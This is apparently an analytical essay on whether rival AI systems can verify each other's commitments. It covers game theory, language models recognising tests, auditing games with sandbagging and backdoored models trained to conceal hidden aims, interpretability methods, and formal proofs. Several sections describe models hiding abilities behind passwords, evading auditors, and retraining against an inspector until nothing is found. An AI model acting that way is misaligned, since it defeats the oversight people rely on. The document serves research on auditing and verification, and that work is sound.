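The same steps rule out any outcome in which a player could gain by changing only its own move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection, which remains stable under any kind of inspection.

A cooperative deal fails if even one player is opaque. A single-player version of the theorem shows that a player whose deviations are undetectable must, in equilibrium, play the best reply to the other's move, which here is always to defect. The other player, however open, will then defect too, since cooperating would give it −1. So an honest party cannot make up for a rival's opacity by revealing more about itself. The proof needs only one look-alike at a time, so the deal also fails if inspection cannot distinguish the program that keeps it from even one version that breaks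 it.

More inspection doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. An inspector might learn the size of a network, the language of its code and the name of the firm that trained it, and still know nothing about whether it will defect. Duclaux and colleagues compare their theorem to Bengt Holmström's principle in contract economics that an extra measurement can improve a contract only if it provides new information about what the agent did.

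### Systems that can recognise a test

The theorem applies directly to testing, the obvious way to examine a system that nobody can read. Suppose one party tries the other's system on a thousand inputs and sees only the responses. A version that gives the same thousand responses but defects on some other input is a look-alike. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing can deter cheating only if the system cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. Oesterheld's simulating program meets that condition by design, but a test conversation given to a language model may contain signs that it is a test.

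*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve language models can tell tests from ordinary use. The models read 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. They answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange arose from a real need or looked constructed to probe the model. A model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Those companies have since released stronger models, so current scores are probably higher.

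Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That is reasonable only if the models answered honestly, and nobody has a good way to check whether a model scored low on purpose to conceal the ability. The sample of real use came from public sources, so it may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Developers and testers already concede that their evidence is weaker when a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and says its results should be weighed alongside the findings on test recognition. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, said in remarks quoted by the newsletter Transformer that the model recognised tests so often that its low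 rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. This does not mean that the model behaves well in tests in order to misbehave later, but a rival deciding whether to rely on it would need some other way to find out whether it does.

### How much transparency the simulated programs needed

Duclaux and colleagues used simulations to explore the range between no sight and full sight. They took the same eight programs as in their full-sight experiments and varied how much information each was given about its opponent. Four of these programs run the opponent against a constant program to test how it behaves.

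Transparency here is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much doubt as a choice among three equally likely ones. One kind of signal shifts belief towards programs that behave like the true opponent, and the other towards programs whose code has a similar structure. The table gives the lowest tested transparency, to the nearest hundredth, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

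| Caution | Signal based on behaviour | Signal based on code structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Full cooperation becomes an equilibrium outcome abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation becomes one at 0.48. Programs that require certainty need full transparency. Code structure is the more helpful signal for incautious programs, while behaviour is more helpful for cautious ones.

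Duclaux and colleagues also repeated their population simulations. At or above the threshold, every population ended in full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below it, nearly all ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were in a few narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations cycled and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

The figure of 0.48 is unsuitable as a target for real inspectors. The sharp jump comes partly from the cut-off rule, which flips a program's conduct as soon as its total passes 0.8. The programs also use their information badly. At any transparency above zero, each of the eight produces a different belief, so a program given the method for producing beliefs could work backwards and identify its opponent exactly, but none of the eight does this.

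A bigger limitation is that the simulation doesn't include deception. Its list of programs is fixed and contains no defector written to resemble DupocBot. A real cheat would learn how the inspection works and then choose from a practically endless supply of programs. The thresholds also depend on a convention about two pairings whose outcomes depend on the unsolved problem in logic mentioned earlier. Under the opposite convention there is no single threshold, because cautious programs can also cooperate in some separate ranges of low transparency. Duclaux and colleagues call their programs toys and leave open whether more transparency always preserves cooperation that was possible with less.

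### Two kinds of error

A party considering a real agreement would want to know how many cheats its inspection may miss and how many honest partners it may wrongly flag as cheats. The following calculation uses invented numbers and assumes that the two parties' inspections err independently.

Suppose an inspection flags a defecting program with probability q and wrongly flags an honest one with probability f. An honest program cooperates unless its inspection flags the other side, in which case it defects. Two honest programs each cooperate with probability 1 − f, which brings the other side 3 and costs 1, so each can expect

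3(1 − f) − (1 − f) = 2(1 − f).

A constant defector gets 3 when the inspection misses it and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3(1 − q). An honest player's is 2(1 − f), so honesty does at least as well as defection when q is at least (1 + 2f)/3. With false alarms at 5 per cent, the inspection must catch about 37 per cent of defectors, so it could miss six in ten and still be accurate enough. With no false alarms, it must catch a third.

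*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) reaches the same one-third threshold in explaining why people so often cooperate with strangers in one-off anonymous experiments. It suggests that people behave as if others might detect their intentions. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate with probability β, and believes that the other would notice a decision to defect, and defect in response, with probability α. Cooperating is then rational if αβb ≥ c, where b is the benefit of the other's cooperation and c is what a player gives up by cooperating. With b = 3, c = 1 and β = 1, α must be at least a third. If β is 0.8, α must be at least about 0.42. If β is below a third, even perfect detection is not enough, because a player who thinks the other will probably defect anyway has little to lose by being caught.

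Repeating a weak inspection can raise q, but only if the misses are independent. A cheat that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, but fails to recognise one test in a hundred, passes 50 independent tests with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. The tests therefore catch it 39 per cent of the time, which is just enough. If all 50 share a feature that reveals them as tests, they may catch it little more often than a single test would. Nobody has measured q for an actual agreement between AI systems. The nearest evidence comes from audits of neural networks, which the next section covers.

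### When betrayal is ruinous

The accuracy requirement calculated so far is lenient because a betrayed player loses only 1, whereas Fearon's gunslinger loses his life. Changing the −1 to −100 and keeping the other payoffs the same shows how a much larger loss affects the requirement.

False alarms now do most of the damage. If one honest program wrongly flags the other, it defects against a partner that is still cooperating, and the partner loses 100. Two honest programs can each expect

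2(1 − f)² + 3f(1 − f) − 100f(1 − f) = (1 − f)(2 − 99f).

This is negative once f exceeds 2/99, or about 2 per cent. At 5 per cent each side loses 2.8 on average, and both would have done better without a deal. The calculation assumes that neither side cheats, so catching more cheats would not reduce the loss.

It helps a great deal if any flag, from either side, openly cancels the deal before anyone is exposed. Both parties then get 0, so a false alarm loses them only the gain they would have made. Two honest parties go ahead with probability (1 − f)², so each can expect 2(1 − f)², or about 1.8 when f is 5 per cent. The parties need a moment between inspecting and acting, and a reliable way to tell each other that the deal is off. Otherwise, one may still be cooperating when the other has stopped.

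Cancellation doesn't protect an honest party from the cheats that inspection misses, so the party loses 100(1 − q) on average when it meets a cheat. A q of about 0.4 is enough to make cheating unprofitable under the new rule, but the honest party still loses an average of 60 per encounter with a cheat. If just 3 per cent of counterparts cheat anyway, out of malice or miscalculation, it is better off making no agreements. Raising q to 0.9 lets it tolerate about 15 per cent. The cheat's gain may also grow with the victim's loss. If a successful betrayal were worth 50 instead of 3, inspection would have to catch about 96 per cent of cheats to deter them.

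The cancelling rule also gives each party a reason to neglect its own inspection. If everyone is honest, every flag is a false alarm, and a party that quietly ignores its flags can expect 1.9 instead of 1.8. But if both parties ignore their flags, neither will catch the other cheating.

Economists have studied a similar problem. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) showed that even slight noise in observing a first mover's choice can destroy the advantage of moving first. The second mover already expects a certain choice and attributes any surprise to noise, so the first mover has no reason to make the expected choice. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied that the noisy game has another equilibrium, which involves some randomness and is close to the one Bagwell had eliminated. Schlag (2001) reports that the outcome without the advantage remains possible under almost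 all of a wide variety of learning and evolutionary processes.

A program that must cancel when the inspection raises a flag avoids the difficulty, provided the other side can verify that it would cancel. The inspection therefore has to cover how a program responds to flags as well as whether it intends to cooperate. A few cheating counterparts also help keep inspectors diligent. In the example with q at 0.9, ignoring flags stops being profitable once about one counterpart in a thousand cheats.

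## Reading what a neural network will do

The calculations in the previous section took the inspection's error rates as given. Those rates can be close to zero for a ten-line program, because a programmer can follow every branch. Nobody wrote a neural network's weights, so an inspector has to work out what they do before judging whether the network will keep a deal.

### What the inspector needs to know

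Suppose two states let a neural network divide a river's water between them for ten years. The inspector needs to know that the network will keep to the agreed shares in every situation the treaty covers, including a drought worse than any on record and a week when one side's pumps have failed. Formally, for every input x that the treaty covers, the network's output must be one that the treaty allows for x.

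Testing cannot establish what a neural network will do in every case, because there are too many possible inputs. A network that reads 100-word messages with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10⁴⁷⁰ of them. Most are gibberish, but a cheat might well choose a meaningless string as the signal for a breach. Reading the network's internals could in principle do better. A programmer who sees the line "if there is a drought, take everything" in a program knows what it will do in a drought without running it.

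### What interpretability methods show

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains thousands of units called neurons, and each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers that reach it and a set of weights. The activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. Interpretability researchers use both to explain what the network does.

A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations. Researchers record the activations while the model gives replies they have labelled honest or dishonest, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. Once trained, the probe can score new replies.

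A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a mixture of a few "features" from a long list. Researchers label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer model.

Circuit tracing follows how some neurons or features affect others, in order to explain how a network reaches a particular answer. Researchers can check the explanation by switching off the neurons or features it includes and seeing whether the answer changes.

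The audits below also use three other tools. The logit lens translates the activations of a middle layer into words, which shows roughly what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in plain English about another model's activations. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour, such as honesty.

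Most of this evidence concerns inputs that somebody has run. If a "betrayal" feature stays inactive through a thousand conversations, the network may have no tendency to betray anyone, or none of the conversations may have contained the signal that would trigger a betrayal. The feature can also be active for an innocent reason, such as when the model is summarising a history of broken treaties.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and other common methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis produced apparent signs of social emotion. An inspector who doesn't check whether a method gives similar results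 on a random network could clear or accuse a counterpart based on noise.

### Searching for hidden aims

The most direct evidence on what inspectors can find comes from auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a hidden flaw and another team looks for it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Language models are often trained using an automated scorer that rates their replies. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit this scorer's supposed biases, for example by recommending bottled water, and to conceal that it was doing so.

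Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model. The three teams that had its weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this contrast in discussing how much access auditors need. But the successful teams' advantage was not limited to the weights, because the training data included documents that described the scorer's quirks, and searching the text could lead straight to the answer.

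Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a replay of the game with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, often because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were both key to winning, but a rival might agree to show its model's weights and withhold the training data.

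Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the auditors' task much harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests. Their red team trained five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and applying probes. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three honest models. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still judged only two of the five models correctly.

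Anthropic's test of its own pre-release audit went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each audit, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. The auditor classified all five models correctly. The agent's own reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because a few incriminating conversations were lost among thousands of others.

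The largest comparison is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right. The most successful tool used a helper model to write many fragments of raw text for the examined model to continue.

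| Audit | What the auditors could use | Hidden flaws found | Honest models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams | None included |
| Marks and colleagues | Messages only | 0 of 1 team | None included |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Transcripts, prompts and probes | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Test conversations, reviewed by a person | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 |
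| Sheshadri and colleagues | Messages only | 35.5% of runs | None included |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Messages and a helper model | 58.0% of runs | None included |

The 58 per cent success rate is higher than the 37 per cent of cheats that an inspector had to catch in the earlier low-stakes example, but the two figures measure different things. The investigator knew that something was hidden in every model, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a treaty inspector who listed ten possible breaches, nine of them imaginary, would not give anyone a reason to cancel the treaty or to sign it.

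The only auditing results without errors come from tests on saboteurs that had no training in concealment. When a red team worked to deceive the auditors, the auditors flagged every honest model. No agreement can work if that happens, because honest parties would never get to cooperate. Five models are far too few to estimate either error rate. Still, a party with a strong motive to cheat would behave more like Taylor and colleagues' red team than like Anthropic's overt saboteurs.

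### What access to the weights adds

A party can send test messages to a rival's system without access to its internals. The case for inspecting those internals therefore depends on how much more an auditor learns from them.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, the gain from tools that use a model's internal activations was small and depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. With the lighter form of concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but left it at about 34 per cent on models that had learned it from example conversations. With the stronger form, which also penalised confessions, the tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points on one kind of model and 3.8 on the other.

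Extra information can hurt because an investigator has to decide what to pursue. Steering towards honesty reduced overall success the most, to 22.3 per cent, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator pursued those. Sparse autoencoders helped the investigator find a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, but the investigator found it in 15 using two tools that only send text to the model.

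Other experiments are more favourable to inspection. The probes in Taylor and colleagues' game detected signs of deception in one sandbagger across many tests, and were much more effective than reading its transcripts, but they also reacted to the honest models' double negatives. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but further layers added little, and for kinds of lie absent from the probes' training, more access did not always help.

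For small networks, an auditor may not need the weights. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, planted relationships in simulated medical networks with up to 38,401 weights and asked GPT-6 Astra to find them. With a tool for running calculations, Astra succeeded in all 39 runs and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It did equally well whether the tool gave it the weights or only the network's predictions. But these networks had at most 20 inputs and the planted relationships affected many patients, so an auditor could explore them thoroughly from outside. That is impossible for a language model that responds to one secret phrase.

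An inspector who has the weights can also retrain a copy of the model. In Taylor and colleagues' game, training on a single correct answer restored every sandbagger's full performance, although it sometimes improved the honest models too. Retraining is useful for checking an agreement that limits what systems can do, but less useful for finding out whether a system will break an agreement, since the inspector would have to know what a betrayal looks like to train the copy on an example of one.

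Better tools will not remove every obstacle, because cryptographic theory shows that some hidden behaviours can be infeasible to find by inspection, even with full access to the network.

### The dispute over single neurons

In 2026 several groups argued that networks are much easier to read than the field had believed. The older view was that a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which is called superposition. If superposition is common, a neuron's activity means little by itself, and researchers must first separate the concepts with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

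*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In the open model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

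On this account, a neuron that seems to detect a jumble of things often began by detecting one and later came to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, tested how well short descriptions capture neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish, with 95 per cent accuracy, passages in which the neuron fired from random text. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations studied raised the Qwen model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

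Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme came to a similar view in November by looking at what neurons add to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the word "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Facts usually depended on many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact.

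The critics mainly dispute how much such readings can show. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. For each token (a piece of text), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that researchers originally wanted interpretability to predict novel behaviour in unexpected situations.

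Readable neurons would be convenient for an agreement because the parties could examine the network itself without having to agree on whose autoencoder to trust. If inneratom-ai is right about size, they would have more to examine, but AI agents can do much of that work.

Neither answer would settle what the network will do in the drought. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, each with two poles, so 2 to 4 per cent of its poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000, which is plenty in which to hide cheating. The tests also measure average behaviour, so a description can score very well while missing a breach that occurs on one input in a million. These findings come mostly from models whose developers were not trying to mislead anyone inspecting the neurons. A developer who expects an inspection could train the network to look harmless.

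### Proving a bound on behaviour

A proof could cover inputs that nobody has tested. Gross and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), tried to turn an understanding of a network into a guarantee about its accuracy. They worked with 151 very small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to pick the largest of a few numbers.

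With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves what it will do, but this soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism. If the network gives larger numbers more weight and then copies the number with the most weight, a mathematician can show, for each pair of numbers, that the larger outweighs the smaller by a safe margin. Checking only 4,096 ordered pairs can therefore cover millions of lists.

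Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees, but at a given length, proofs based on a more faithful account of the network's mechanism gave stronger ones. The main obstacle was the small irregularities that training leaves in the weights. A proof that cannot explain them must assume that their worst-case effects all occur at once, and these add up until the proof guarantees almost nothing. Yip and colleagues later extended the approach to part of a small network that does modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, but that network is far smaller than a language model with billions of weights.

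Researchers have proved weaker properties of larger networks. For example, some verification programs can show that no slight change to a particular photograph will alter how an image classifier labels it. Such a proof covers only photographs very similar to that one, but the river treaty would require a proof covering every input it mentions.

Accuracy bounds would not be enough for a treaty either. A proof that a network is right on 99 per cent of 17 million inputs allows about 170,000 errors, and a party that wants to cheat needs only one. The parties would also have to define mathematically what the proof must show, which is harder for "shares the water fairly in an emergency" than for "picks the largest number".

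DupocBot, the program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, would therefore defect against a present-day language model, even one that would have cooperated. A faster prover would change this only if a reasonably short proof existed. For a network with no simple mechanism, the shortest proof may not be much shorter than checking every input.

### Stronger inspectors

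One hopeful reply is that AI systems will read networks far better than people do. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text, with no way to run code. Astra had to identify which model wrote gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword.

Astra identified the bad model in all 10 attempts when the two models came from separate training runs. It was right in 7 of 10 when the bad model was the clean one with a little extra training, which could easily be luck. It never found the keyword or described the behaviour. With the separately trained models, it had noticed some rarely used tokens that bore traces of training and mistook them for the trigger.

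A harder test used pairs of small add-ons that change a model's behaviour, with one malicious add-on in each pair. When the malicious add-on made the model lie or run a scam, Astra identified it in 23 of 32 pairs. Astra did no better than chance when the add-on contained a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour triggered by a keyword. An agreement between parties who expect cheating is much more like the backdoor case.

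This was a three-day project with severe restrictions, and Liu and Yang's results show how much a calculation tool can help. The investigator in Sheshadri and colleagues' audits was also far weaker than the best current models. Success rates on existing tests will probably rise.

But a party with something to hide can use the same progress. It can run a copy of the inspector on its own network, see what the inspector catches, and retrain the network until the inspector finds nothing. The stronger concealment training in Sheshadri and colleagues' models already works somewhat like this, since it uses confessions extracted by an automated attacker as examples of what not to say. Keeping the inspector secret would make this kind of retraining harder, but the inspected party would then have to accept the findings of a machine it had never examined. An inspecting party with much greater ability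 might overcome these problems, but rivals of similar strength will not have that advantage.

### Shared parts and readable designs

Systems with common components might understand each other more easily. If both parties start from the same public model, the inspector can ignore most of the network and study what each side changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of altered models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that most of the methods they tested for removing hazardous knowledge from a model seem to hide it instead. An inspector could use the same technique to check whether a party has kept a promise to delete a capability.

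A flaw that was already in the shared model will not show up as a difference in the comparison. Small changes can also be hard to interpret, as Astra's trouble with the lightly retrained model shows. Rival developers who built their systems separately would have to give up years of work to start again from a common base.

A more ambitious idea is for developers to make whole systems readable or, as Leskelä suggested, for the systems to redesign themselves to be readable. There is some evidence that modest changes can make a network much easier to read. When Cammarata applied ordinary architectural improvements to an old image-recognition network, without changing its size or training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99 per cent.

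Goworek and colleagues give an example of what full readability would look like. They had Astra write the weights of a network for playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks. Two AI agents then analysed such a network without running it and translated it into ordinary code within about six minutes. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The agents also established that the network ignores the bricks in every possible game, which is the kind of finding a treaty inspector wants.

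The network was so easy to read because Astra had designed a short program and then expressed it as weights. There is no such program for recognising handwritten digits. On that task, the networks whose weights Astra set by hand were correct about 50 per cent of the time, while a network of the same shape that learned from examples was correct 97 per cent of the time. Even a simple method that compares each image with the average picture of each digit scored 82 per cent.

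If readable systems lag this far behind on the tasks that matter, a party will use one only when the agreement is worth more than the lost performance. Some researchers argue that many different models can usually do a job about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be understandable. Leskelä doubts that this holds for general intelligence, especially under competition. Dividing a system into small readable modules might reduce the performance loss, but Leskelä questions that too, because a capable system could use an innocent-looking module dishonestly.

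## Acting through a small or jointly built program

A network that nobody can read can still be party to an agreement if a readable program carries out the agreement. The two states on the river could let a program of a few dozen lines control their sluice gates. Their networks would still forecast rainfall and submit requests for water, but only the program could move the gates. An inspector would read the program and check that nothing else can move the gates, without needing to inspect the networks. Even DupocBot could cooperate with such a program, because a proof about a few dozen lines can be short.

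### A program that holds what is at stake

Suppose the treaty allows the upstream state at most 60 per cent of the water. The program keeps two running totals: F, all the water that has reached the dam, and T, the water that the upstream state has taken. It follows one rule:

> When the upstream state requests an amount r, release r or 0.6F − T, whichever is smaller, and add that amount to T.

Both totals start at 0, so T is initially no more than 0.6F. If that is true before a release, it is true afterwards, because the release is at most 0.6F − T. Between releases, F can only grow. So T stays within the limit after any number of requests of any size, including requests nobody tested. A cheat could not use a secret trigger phrase, because the program accepts only a number.

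Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to real software and has a computer check every step. Engineers write a mathematical specification of what the program must do and pair it with a model of what each machine instruction does to memory. They then prove that every possible run of the program on that model meets the specification.

It doesn't matter who writes the proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model's mistakes in writing one don't matter, because a small checking program will reject an invalid proof. This suits rival states, since one state's AI could write both the program and the proof, and the other state would only have to read the specification and run its own checker.

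A rival could then attack the proof checker itself. Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for bugs in proof checkers and found seven ways to make one of them, Rocq, accept a proof of something false. Rocq's developers have fixed these, but a rival with a strong AI would look for more. The parties might therefore want to check the same proof with several independently written checkers, which Lean's design allows.

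They could also prove that the checker itself is correct. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker that runs inside an operating system and examines small programs that come with their own proofs. It never crashed, hung or leaked memory when tested on about 64 million corrupted proofs. The same test exposed at least five bugs in another checker.

### What a proof costs and what it covers

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for almost everyone. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware). Klein (2009) describes the proof that seL4 always behaves as its specification requires. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, the proof ran to 200,000 lines and covered 7,500 lines of C code. *seL4 verification* puts the work at about 20 person-years, and the group puts it at 25, including design and programming.

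Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs use). The libraries came from a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library strange inputs and check for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned each test into a mathematical statement about every input up to a certain size, Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, notes that the proofs come to 180 million lines, so nobody will read them all.

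EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the team's proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmers had marked as always true). The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V chip. They don't rule out other kinds of bug. The work took a few weeks.

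Comparing those few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates how much the work has shrunk, because "does not crash" is a far weaker property than "does what its specification requires". A gate program could give all the water to one state without ever crashing. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that it could not prove, so the 123 libraries are the successes from a larger set. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), mentions that one part of the project went further and proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression method, conforms to its published standard.

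A fairer comparison is with xv6, a small teaching kernel that Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified with AI agents in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). Their theorem covers the compiled program down to how the chip fetches each instruction, including when several processor cores run at once and when power fails at any moment. If a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors. The two researchers still had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. But even if both worked full time for the 102 days the project took, that is just over half a person-year.

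| Verified code | What the proof establishes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 7,500 lines of C | Behaves as its specification requires | About 20 person-years |
| 239 test programs for 123 libraries | No crash, memory error or failed assertion on inputs under 64 MB | A few weeks |
| xv6, 6,657 lines of C and assembly | Keeps its internal rules, and gives only permitted output for a range of commands | 102 days |

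All of these are much larger than a program for sharing water, so cost should no longer stop two parties from verifying such a program. The program can also run on an ordinary chip. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most servers.

The parties would need to choose carefully what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem limits what xv6 may print but doesn't require it to print anything. A program that holds two parties' deposits could satisfy a similar theorem even if it froze forever with the money inside, so the parties would also want a proof that it eventually pays out. If the program handles confidential data, they would want a proof that it doesn't leak one side's data to the other, which the xv6 theorem doesn't cover either.

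### Building a new machine together

Tim Freeman proposed that one AI, A, could prove to another, B, what code it runs by replacing itself. A builds a new machine from scratch while B watches, so B can see which code goes into it. A then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down. B never has to inspect A's own code, because A no longer controls anything.

Wei Dai realised in 2009 that two AIs could use the same technique to merge, and named it secure joint construction. It has four steps:

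1. The AIs exchange proposals until they agree on a design.
2. They build a machine to that design, and each monitors the whole process.
3. Each transfers its resources to the machine.
4. Both shut down.

States could give the machine control of whatever the agreement covers without shutting down themselves. The sluice-gate program would be a modest example if both states built and installed it together.

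A critic asked Dai for a version simple enough to program, and he described a construction service. Each player submits a program, and the service builds one machine for each different program it receives. Each player then decides whether to let its machine play for it. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if both players let it play for them and otherwise defects. If both do, each gets 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. A player who submits a different program or keeps its own move faces a machine that defects and gets at most 0, so neither gains by changing its plan.

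Dai conjectured that AIs can achieve exactly the same cooperation by reading each other's source code as by merging. He reasoned that AIs that knew each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, which would make them much like a single machine spread over several places.

Two commenters, writing as Benja and cousin_it, compared a simple two-player program game with a game in which each player names a joint plan and a fallback, and the joint plan takes effect only if both name the same plan. If the joint plan can include coin tosses, the two games have the same stable outcomes, which are all those that give each player at least its threat point.

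The two parties who want to meet but prefer different places can settle the choice with a coin toss. If they swap programs, each can include a random 0 or 1, and the programs can add the numbers and go to one place if the sum is even and the other if it is odd. Dai pointed out that a party who sees the other's number first can choose its own to get the place it wants. A joint machine can avoid this by tossing the coin after both parties have finished building it.

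The result shows which agreements each method could enforce if it worked, but it does not make either method easy. Parties who watch a neural network being built can see which weights go into it, but not what those weights do. So joint construction helps most when the design is already readable. Two parties who trained a network together would keep each other from secretly planting a backdoor, as long as each could vet all the training data. They would still have to find any harmful behavior the network had learned that neither of them intended.

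Another critic objected that somebody has to transfer first. Neither party can safely commit to cooperating until it sees that the other has handed over its resources. Dai replied that the parties can program the machine to make an unmatched transfer harmless. If only one party transfers, the machine acts exactly as that party would have acted alone. It carries out the cooperative plan only after both have transferred. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner does not transfer then gets 0 instead of −1.

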